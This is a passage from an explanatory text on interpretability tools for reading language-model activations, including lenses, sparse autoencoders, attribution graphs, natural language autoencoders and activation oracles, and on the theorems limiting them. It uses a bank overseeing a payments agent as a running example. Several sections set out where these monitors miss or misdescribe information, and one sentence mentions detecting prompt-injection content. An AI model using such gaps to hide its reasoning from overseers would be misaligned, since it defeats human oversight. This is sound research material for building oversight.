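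The bank has to know in advance what to look for, and it needs labeled examples. The probe may also learn something that only accompanies the label. If most of the fraudulent emails contain the word "urgent", w may point toward urgency. Accuracy on the training emails is weak evidence that the probe works, because when activations have 4,096 entries, a probe can fit any labels on 4,097 examples unless the examples line up in some special way. The bank should therefore test the probe on new emails, including polite fraudulent emails and urgent but genuine invoices.

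### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A model's output layer multiplies the final activation by a table, W, that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation from a middle layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model performs before its output layer. The method needs no labels or training, and it produces a ranked list of tokens for each layer and position. But it assumes that a middle layer encodes information in the same way as the final layer. This assumption holds fairly well near the end of the model, since each layer adds to the existing activation instead of replacing it. In earlier layers the lists often make no sense.

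Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, corrects for the difference with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry measures how much one number in a final activation changes when one number in the middle activation changes slightly. The researchers computed these tables for 1,000 prompts and averaged them over every position t and every position t′ from t onward:

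J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J is the identity matrix, as if the remaining layers changed nothing. For example, a model whose activations have only two numbers might use the first as the output score for "paid" and the second as the output score for "scam". If a middle layer's activation h is (1, 0), the logit lens ranks "paid" first. But if the later layers on average swap the two numbers, Jh is (0, 1), and the Jacobian lens ranks "scam" first.

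The averaging is meant to remove anything specific to one prompt. It leaves the words that an activation tends to make the model write, now or later, across many contexts. An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a linear map for each layer, but it trains the map to predict the model's final output. In Anthropic's comparison, the tuned lens tended to show the answer early and miss the steps before it.

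The Jacobian lens can show those steps. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it lists "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lists at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. When Sonnet 4.5 processed search results containing suspicious instructions, the lists included the tokens "prompt" and "injection". A similar warning about the supplier's email would help the bank employee.

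A list of tokens has no grammar, so if "supplier", "email" and "fake" appear together, the employee cannot tell whether the supplier or only the email is fake. The lens also misses concepts that no single token names. In roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they just predict the next token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced the noise by sorting activations into clusters, computing a Jacobian for each and largely discarding the clusters that gave poor lists. Their J++ lens is still one linear map per layer, so it produces lists of single tokens too.

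Anthropic calls the part of the latent space that the lens captures the J-space. It consists of activations that combine a small number of the lens's directions, usually at most 25, and it accounts for no more than a tenth of the variance in activations. Anthropic also reports that the J-space plays no role in most of what a language model does, including writing fluently and recalling simple facts. Copying an account number from an email may be equally routine for a payments agent, so the lens's lists might contain nothing unusual even if the agent copied the wrong number.

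### Sparse autoencoders

The lenses can only describe an activation in the model's own tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a separate vocabulary of features. The reason for doing this is the superposition hypothesis, which Šekrst and Geld summarize: a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts have to overlap. An SAE tries to separate them in two steps:

f = ReLU(Uh + c)

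ĥ = Vf + b

U, V, c and b are learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and V contains the direction that belongs to each feature. The result, ĥ, is a reconstruction of the activation. In the classic version, training keeps the directions at a fixed length and minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

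The sparsity penalty influences which concepts the reader sees. Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for "invoice", (0, 1) is the direction for "urgent", and an email produces the activation (2, 2). Two features with a strength of 2 each rebuild it exactly, with a total penalty of 4λ. One diagonal feature for "urgent invoice" also rebuilds it exactly, with a strength of 2.83 and a penalty of 2.83λ. An SAE with all three features available will use the combined one because its penalty is lower. An employee who watches the "urgent" feature would then see a zero, although the email is urgent.

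Features also come without labels, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes one. Researchers then check how well the label predicts the feature's activity in other text. Šekrst and Geld note that this check cannot distinguish a label that describes what the feature does from one that describes something correlated with it. For example, a feature labeled "payment fraud" might respond to new bank details instead, and the bank might discover this only when the feature activated for an honest supplier that had changed banks.

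There are also far too many feature readings to go through. If 100 features are active at each token, 1,000 tokens of text produce 100,000 readings, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it wrongly answered 95. An ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the SAE trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

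An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But when it had to pick the matching turn out of ten, it was right 74 percent of the time with the averaged features and 95 percent with the ordinary ones. Averaging seems to give a better summary but lose some detail, which could include an account number.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how one feature led to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) connects features into attribution graphs. The method first replaces the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are hard to read. Each transformer layer contains an MLP besides attention, and the MLP processes each token's activation separately. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE trained to imitate the MLPs. Each of its features takes its input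 from the activation at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The training again combines a reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.

When researchers replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. That rate is too low for the replacement model to explain a particular output. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in and freeze the attention weights at the values the original model computed. The corrected model reproduces the original output exactly on that one prompt.

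Freezing also makes the links between features easy to calculate. The link from feature s to feature t is the strength of s multiplied by a weight:

link(s → t) = aₛ × wₛₜ

Suppose a feature for the account number in the email has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5 toward a feature for writing that number, so its link is 3 × 0.5 = +1.5. A feature for "our bank details have changed" has a strength of 2 and a weight of −0.4, so its link is −0.8. With no other links, the target feature receives 0.7. The negative link remains visible, so the employee could see evidence against the payment. CAGE, the graph method for token attribution, would have set that link to zero.

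The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. Software prunes it to about a tenth of its nodes, and by default the pruned graph explains about 20 percent less of the model's behavior than the full graph. The researchers then group similar features by hand. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the simplified graph, a path leads from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing its first letter in the right place, and then to a feature for writing "DAG". The transcoder's errors appear as nodes with no incoming links, so any path traced back to one ends there.

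The word "National" has hardly any influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention weights, which the method takes as given. This is a serious gap for the payments agent, because attention helps determine which document it takes an account number from. The graph could show that the digits came from the email without showing why the model used the email instead of the invoice. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention as well. If the activations behind a query and a key are sums of features, their attention score splits into contributions from pairs of features, such as "payment due" at one token and "account number" at another.

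Even then, the graph describes a copy of the model that matches the original on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near a single point. The copy and the original may reach the same output in different ways, so the researchers also alter features in the original to check the graph's predictions, which mostly hold.

All of this takes a lot of work for each prompt. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term goal of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations directly.

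### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activation in sentences rather than tokens, features or graphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a concept, with the activation inserted where a token's numbers would normally go. It then writes four or five short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the description, and a learned linear map with a constant added turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

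Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a token, because they have never received one. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts at random points, record the activation at each cut and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text before it. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

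Claude writes these summaries under instructions to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the cut, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduces unknown biases. If a finished NLA's text sounds like an account of a model's thoughts, that may be partly because the NLA was first trained to imitate another model's guesses about them.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer's reward rises as the squared error of the rebuilt activation falls, and training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce its error. This objective does not require readable English, and in some early experiments without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. A penalty for departing too far from the warm-start style helps to prevent this. In the finished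 systems, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, so the pair does not seem to rely on a hidden code in the wording.

The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average of all activations. The denominator is the error of a baseline that always outputs the average, regardless of the description. If the NLA's error is 0.2 and the baseline's is 0.8, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The warm start alone typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

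An FVE of 0.75 means that a description accounts for three-quarters of the variance. It doesn't show how much of the description is true or how much of what matters it contains. Like the PCA plot, FVE can miss important information that accounts for little variance. For the supplier emails, a description that conveyed topic and language perfectly but omitted every sign of fraud would score 0.93. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance, so a description could in principle miss all of it and still score well.

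In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the descriptions from their NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B soon got better during training at revealing how the model had solved a math problem and when a book was written. The descriptions then got worse at both, although reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that the descriptions lost details that are useful to an auditor but contribute little to reconstruction, and gained details that contribute more.

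The original NLAs take their input from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The new verbalizer gets activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of earlier positions. In a short final phase of training, an AI judge rewards true claims about the text and penalizes false ones. This made the descriptions more accurate, but when the researchers used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Vague claims are less likely to be wrong, so a description's accuracy score can rise while the description becomes less useful to an employee.

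An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, which limits how much an operator could read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA made for one model also works on lightly retrained versions, with little loss in FVE, so the bank may not have to train its own.

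An activation oracle, by contrast, answers a question. In the version from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the prompt contains the number of a layer, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, software adds one activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

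The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the original activation's direction but not its length. NLAs also rescale activations.

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions given to a model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after a passage. The researchers could take the correct answers from the text. Training an NLA requires only activations to reconstruct, not correct answers. The original oracles used activations from one layer at a time, while a newer method in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) supplies them from every layer.

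The bank employee could ask an oracle whether the account numbers in the invoice and the email match, which an NLA's description might never cover. But the oracle can guess an answer from the question itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence. If an NLA's description mentions fraud when nobody asked about it, that should worry the employee more than an oracle's "yes" to "Is this email fraudulent?" When they tested oracles, simply rewording the question shifted scores by as much as 10 percent in either direction.

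The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues were also not trained to express uncertainty, so they often answered with little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in one set of safety tests were too generic to check. A "no" is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation represents a concept from whether the oracle can put that concept into words. An activation may therefore represent fraud even if the oracle fails to report it.

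Another objection to both NLAs and oracles is what *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion. A model trained to predict nearby words may answer by rewriting the text instead of interpreting the activation. If the email contains "please pay today" and the description mentions a request for prompt payment, the employee learns nothing they couldn't have read in the email.

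### Present, used and truly described

Suppose the bank's software displays "The agent recognized the email as a fraud." This is right only if the activations contain information about the fraud, the agent uses that information, and "recognized as a fraud" describes it accurately. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

A linear probe that works on new and varied emails is good evidence that the model encodes the information, but it cannot show that the model uses it. Testing whether it does requires changing the part of the activation that encodes the information and seeing whether the transfer changes.

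Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens illustrates the difference. Researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it or continue the passage. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lists about equally often for each task. When the researchers replaced the lens's representation of Spanish with that of French, Claude named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it continued the passage in Spanish. Writing Spanish evidently relied on a different representation of the same fact. Similarly, "scam" might appear in the lists for the payments agent and affect its answer if someone asked about the email, but have no effect on the transfer.

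A good reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system of this type by Chalnev. Its descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better, so the descriptions left out information that a simple formula could extract.

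Evidence that a model uses a representation does not establish that the representation has been described correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA's text so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and the corresponding change to the activation made Claude choose odd numbers more often. They treat this as evidence about what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld object, as they did to the claim about test awareness, that the edit shows a causal connection to the choice, but that changing a representation of the task instructions would have had the same effect.

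The bank would face this problem with a description such as "The agent believes the invoice is genuine." Suppose that weakening the corresponding part of the activation stops the payment. The agent clearly uses that part, but it might represent only that the invoice has the usual layout. To distinguish the two, the bank could give the agent a forged invoice with a perfect layout and a genuine one with a messy layout. It would also have to give the agent evidence of the forgery, such as a supplier record with a different account number. Otherwise, the forgery could fool even an agent that assesses whether invoices are genuine, and both descriptions would predict the same result.

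## Mathematical results on what these explanations can guarantee

Some limits of these explanations follow from their definitions, and a proof can establish them for a whole class of models. Each result applies to a system like the bank's payments agent only if the system meets the proof's assumptions.

### Different attention maps with the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that the output of an attention head often does not determine its weights. Suppose a head draws on three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. If all the weight is on the middle token, the output is 1. If half the weight is on each outer token, the output is also 1. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, but the same thing happens with weights it can produce:

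0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1

The middle token is the brightest on one map and the dimmest on the other.

This happens because there are more weights than conditions on them. With n tokens and d numbers in each value, the output fixes d weighted sums, and the weights must also add up to 1. That leaves at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. In the example, the one such way is to move weight from the middle token equally to its two neighbors. A head with 128 numbers in each value has at least 1,871 such ways on a prompt of 2,000 tokens.

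*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the size of the key vectors matters too. A head calculates its weights from queries and keys, so it may be unable to produce some alternative weights. It can produce both sets in the example if the keys are 0, 1 and 0, since a query of 2.08 gives the first set and a query of −0.69 gives the second.

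Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. They tried this on BERT, an older language model with 64 numbers in each value. The corrected weights matched the originals for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, but differed more as the texts got longer. In the middle layers, the correction removed a peak in attention to the tokens that separate sentences. The corrected weights can be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a correction that gives unique weights and keeps them as probabilities.

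An attention map still correctly shows the one set of weights the model computes for a given prompt, despite the theorem. The two sets in the example would also respond differently if the middle value rose from 1 to 2 and the weights stayed the same. The output would then be 1.8 with the first set and 1.2 with the second. But when the map highlights an account number, the employee can't conclude that the agent needed that weight to write the transfer, since a head with a very different map could have made the same contribution.

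### Questions that attribution scores cannot answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

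Completeness sounds desirable, but it ties the scores to the wrong comparison. Let x be the amount on the invoice, scaled so that 0 is a blank invoice and 1 is €48,200, and let f be an agent's score for paying. The employee wants to know whether a slightly larger amount would make the agent more or less likely to pay. Consider two agents:

- Agent A: f = x
- Agent B: f = 4x up to x = 0.5, and f = 3 − 2x after that

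For both agents, f is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual amount, so a complete method must give the amount a score of 1. Yet a larger invoice would make agent A more likely to pay and agent B less likely. The amount would also score 1 for a third agent, whose f levels off at 1 just before the actual amount, even though a small change in the amount wouldn't affect that agent's output. If we add inputs that these agents ignore, linearity requires the amount to keep the same score.

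The theorem extends this to any two kinds of behavior that a user might want to tell apart by changing one input. It has three conditions:

1. The input can vary continuously around its actual value. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for inputs that take more than a few distinct values.
2. The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
3. The class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in either way inside that range and bend as necessary outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

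Then any rule that relies only on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a behavior when the model has it, and specificity is the probability that it doesn't report the behavior when the model lacks it. Each is calculated for the model in the class on which the rule does worst. A coin flip reaches the limit, with 0.5 on each.

The theorem describes worst cases, so its limits may not apply when more is known about the model. If the model is linear, for example, the usual methods describe it correctly. But the methods also fail on ordinary trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. Gradients provably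 work for sufficiently small changes, but replacing one account number with another is too large a change for that guarantee to apply.

The theorem doesn't directly cover heatmaps that treat each word as either present or absent, because each input then has only two values. The evenly split Shapley values for the duplicated account number showed that these heatmaps have a similar problem.

The remedy is to decide on the question first and then run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output never changes by more than L per unit of input, and the user wants to know whether it changes by at least ε anywhere within a range δ. Bilodeau and colleagues' test runs the model at n random points in the range. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real change with probability

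1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough to detect the change 92 percent of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. The researchers estimate that a detection rate above 90 percent takes about 20,000 runs for ten inputs.

The bank usually has a narrower question, such as whether the agent would still pay if the email contained a different account number. Software can make that change and run the agent again, several times if its output is partly random. But the formula offers no guarantee here, because text has no useful L. A single digit can reverse the agent's decision, so testing one altered number doesn't show what would happen with another.

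### Distances that a plot cannot keep

A two-dimensional plot of activations cannot always preserve the distances between them. Suppose the activations for four supplier emails are all at distance 1 from each other, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. On a flat page, three of the dots must form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The only point equally far from all three is the triangle's center, which is 0.58 from each corner, so the fourth dot cannot be at distance 1 from all of them.

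The distortion is also fairly large. Any four dots on a page include three that form an angle of at least 90 degrees. The side opposite that angle is at least 1.41 times as long as the shorter of the other two sides. Even in the best plot, therefore, some pairs of emails appear 41 percent further apart than others.

Principal component analysis does not produce a unique plot of these four emails, because they vary equally in every direction. One valid plot shows them as the corners of a square, and another shows three of them around the fourth, which an employee might easily take for the most typical email. Both plots keep exactly two-thirds of the variance. When each activation contains several thousand numbers, thousands of points can be equally far from one another, and a plot of those would distort the distances far more.

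Real activations may be easier to plot accurately. If they lie close to a plane, a plot can be nearly exact, and even a distorted plot may correctly show which emails are neighbors. The bank can check by comparing distances in the plot with distances between the full activations.

### Information that reconstruction does not reward

A description in words doesn't have to fit on a page, but the training of natural language autoencoders can fail to account for useful information in another way. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the verbalizer's reward for a good reconstruction depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description.

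They use an example with four equally likely directions. To make it concrete, suppose the directions represent what the payments agent found in the two documents:

| Direction | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Right (1, 0) | The account numbers match |
| Left (−1, 0) | The account numbers differ |
| Up (0, 1) | Only the invoice has a number |
| Down (0, −1) | Only the email has a number |

The description "Both documents have an account number" rules out up and down. The employee would want to know this, but it doesn't help the reconstructor. If the reconstructor guesses right, its squared error is 0 when the answer is right and 4 when it is left, for an average of 2. Without any description, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess does better, because the lowest possible average error is

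2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that remain possible. Left and right cancel to zero, and so do all four directions together.

The description "The numbers match, or only the invoice has one" also rules out two of the four directions, but the remaining two, right and up, average to (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. The error falls to 0.59, so the verbalizer receives a higher reward for this odd statement than for the more natural one.

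The formula assumes activations of length 1, a fixed verbalizer and the best possible reconstructor. Real activations will rarely cancel exactly, so the verbalizer probably gets some reward for conveying most useful information. It may also mention unrewarded facts because it learned to during its warm start. Still, an employee shouldn't treat a fact's absence from a description as evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

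Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy could point either right or up, a description saying that both documents have a number settles which it is. Under ideal conditions, the new reward for that description is about one bit, because it halves the possibilities. Confabulation also increased less in their tests, but the reward still depends on predicting the activation, so it can favor a claim that the text doesn't support.

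### Many circuits for one behavior

Attribution graphs and similar methods aim to recover the procedure a model follows. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A bank might use this rule to hold a payment when exactly one of two documents mentions new bank details.

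A network could compute the XOR of inputs a and b as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a." The two procedures give the same output for all four combinations of inputs but have different intermediate steps, so telling which one the network follows would require looking inside it.

The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that produce the right outputs on their own, and then for logical rules that fit the neurons in each circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each. They also did the reverse, starting with a procedure and looking for neurons that match its intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step and changing its neurons always had the same effect on the output. With just two candidate procedures, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

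The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of these circuits probably differ only in a connection that has no effect, which would inflate the counts. But preferring the simplest candidate still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from their toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

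They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. It may be enough for an explanation to predict what the model does and help people control the model. For the XOR network, the bank could accept either procedure, because both correctly predict all four decisions. A payments agent, however, has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so two circuits could match its behavior on every invoice the bank tries and still predict different actions for a forged one.

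### Training a model to fit its explanations

One response to these results is to specify in advance which changes an explanation has to predict. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs, define faithfulness relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ. An intervention is a change to the input or the activations. The definition has two conditions. The first, agreement, requires that for every intervention in the set

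|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the observed change in the output score and Δ̂ is the change that the attribution predicts. The second, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs or activations. Otherwise its reaction may only show how it handles something unfamiliar.

This makes precise Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. When either copy of the account number is enough for the agent to pay, each copy has a deletion score of 0. These scores are exactly right if the set contains only single deletions. If it also contains the deletion of both copies, the scores imply no change but the output falls by 1, so the scores fail at any tolerance below 1.

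Madsen and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, to meet such conditions. It learned to write by filling in masked tokens, so a mask is a familiar way to represent missing information. A concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer and splits the final activation into three parts. The score of each possible token y is then an exact sum:

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + e · W_y

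W_y is the output layer's row of numbers for that token. The vector k combines known concepts, whose labels come from a library of more than 33,000. The vector u combines unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels, and e is the remainder.

Suppose a known concept labeled "invoices" contributes 0.7 to a score of 2.4 for the token "pay." Removing its contribution at the last step lowers the score to exactly 1.7, so agreement holds with a tolerance of zero. But the guarantee covers only that step, and the layers that determine how strongly the concept is active are still opaque. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to have explained the whole model.

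In the version trained to follow instructions, known and unknown concepts together accounted for 89 percent of the total size of the contributions. The share an employee could read is smaller, because the unknown concepts have no labels. The labels did fairly well in a small study of 34 concepts, in which people saw words typical of each concept and rated how well different labels fitted them. The library's labels, written by a language model, averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people.

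The model's general abilities were modest. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent. The instruction-trained version averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, against 27.9 to 55.4 percent for five other models. Madsen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the other models' use of 2 to 16 times as much training compute. In controlled comparisons on smaller models, the performance loss from adding the concept module didn't grow with scale. They kept the remainder because dropping it, which would have raised the concepts' share to 100 percent, hurt performance too much.

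The guarantee is weaker for input tokens. Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the effect of replacing it with a mask, but they calculate it using integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. In training, each position contains either a token or a mask, never a blend of the two, although they describe the whole path from mask to token as familiar to the model. Integrated gradients is also complete and linear whatever the baseline, so the limit that Bilodeau and colleagues proved still applies. Its scores can still differ from the effects of masking, as they differed from the effects of deletion for the duplicated account number. The bank could avoid this discrepancy by masking the tokens and rerunning the model, which is a valid test for a model trained on masks.

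## Experiments that change the input, the attention or the activations

If an explanation correctly names a cause, changing that cause should change the model's output. For example, if a heatmap highlights the account number in the supplier's email, removing that number should affect the transfer. If a description of the activations mentions suspected fraud, weakening that part of the activations should make the payments agent more likely to pay.

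These experiments can mislead in two ways. A real cause may seem to have no effect because something else takes over. For example, if an invoice gives the account number twice, deleting one copy may change nothing because the model can use the other. A change may also affect the output only because it disrupts the model. Deleting 20 random words from an invoice could also stop a payment, so a good experiment compares the targeted change with a random change of the same size.

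### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention maps on models that classify text or answer questions. Most of these models used a design that predates the transformer, in which a recurrent network read the text word by word in both directions and a single attention layer took a weighted average of the resulting activations.

Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention ranked words in the same order as other methods. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. For movie reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two agreed on just over two-thirds of the pairs. For posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out deletion agreed with each other noticeably more than either agreed with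 attention.

The researchers then changed the weights and left everything else alone. In one negative review, the model put most of its attention on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Jain and Wallace found weights that concentrated on "was" instead and produced the same 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They concluded that people should not treat highlighted words as responsible for an output. Serrano and Smith raised similar doubts that year in *Is Attention Interpretable?*

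Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison of rankings but not their argument from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

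Alternative attention weights are also easy to find, as Brunner and colleagues' theorem implies. A movie review in the dataset has 179 tokens on average, and the model reduces it to one number. Since the weights must also sum to one, there are 177 independent ways to change them without changing that number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran their own tests, first forcing the attention layer to weight every word equally. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital records of possible diabetes. A model that works equally well without its learned attention weights is a poor test of whether those weights explain anything, so the researchers dropped the news data.

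Next, the researchers trained entire models to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, but the new weights differed less from the originals than the ones set by hand. To compare the original and new weights, the researchers gave each set to a simpler network that reads every word in isolation. On movie reviews, this network's F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered. On anemia records, however, the new weights did as well as the originals, with 0.932 against 0.931.

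Later work left the question partly open. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method did not produce different weights in either question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a large difference in weights does not show whether the new map is misleading or another valid explanation.

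Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply weakens the case against attention, but it doesn't help the bank employee much. Both sides accept that attention and deletion rank words differently. An employee who wants to know whether the agent would still pay without the email needs to delete the email and run the agent again.

### Raising the attention on function words

The 2019 experiments used classifiers. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention in small models that generate text. They started from the observation that attention falls with distance. In GPT-2, a token 80 places back gets on average 92 percent less attention than one 5 places back. Function tokens, their term for articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, might therefore act as relays for information.

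If so, more attention to function tokens should help. The researchers added up to 2 to the scores of these tokens before the softmax, in every layer and head. Adding 2 multiplies a token's weight by 7.4 before rescaling. They confirmed that average attention on function tokens rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B, but there was almost no overall benefit:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the extra attention |
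|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 1.6 points better at 10 to 30 tokens, 0.3 points worse at 40 to 90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5 points worse |

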